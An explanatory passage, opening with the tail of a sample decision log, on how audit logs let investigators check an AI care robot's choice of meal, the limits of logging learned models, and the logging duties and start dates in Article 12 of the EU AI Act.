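options    frozen meal 7,674 | toast 9,126 | local pizza 10,331
reason     lowest total
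action     requested: frozen meal | executed: frozen meal
```

The camera image lets an auditor check whether the agent's beliefs were true. The version number identifies the values the agent used, which someone may have edited since. An auditor who read today's file instead could blame or clear the wrong setting. The list of rejected options shows whether the planner failed to consider a better meal, such as a salad in the fridge. With the recorded reason, the auditor can recompute the decision and check whether the program followed its own rule.

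For a learned part, the log can include only some of these lines. It can store a network's inputs, version and output so that investigators can run the network again, but they can't cite a line of code as the reason for the output. Developers can also store a language model's written reasoning, but they should label it as text the model produced, since it may not have determined the action. Detailed logs also reduce privacy, because the care robot's camera images show someone's home.

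Article 12 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, will require high-risk AI systems to be capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after its sale, and oversee its operation. The article sets a more detailed minimum only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. These must record when each use began and ended, the database they searched, the inputs that produced a match, and the people who verified the result.

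These duties do not apply yet. They start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, according to the amended text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*. For high-risk AI built into regulated products, they start on 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. By October 2026, the only published harmonised standard for high-risk systems concerned quality management, so companies lacked one for logging. Article 12 does not mention rejected options or the version of a value module, so a care robot's maker could keep a log that satisfies the article's general wording but does not show an auditor why the user got the frozen meal.
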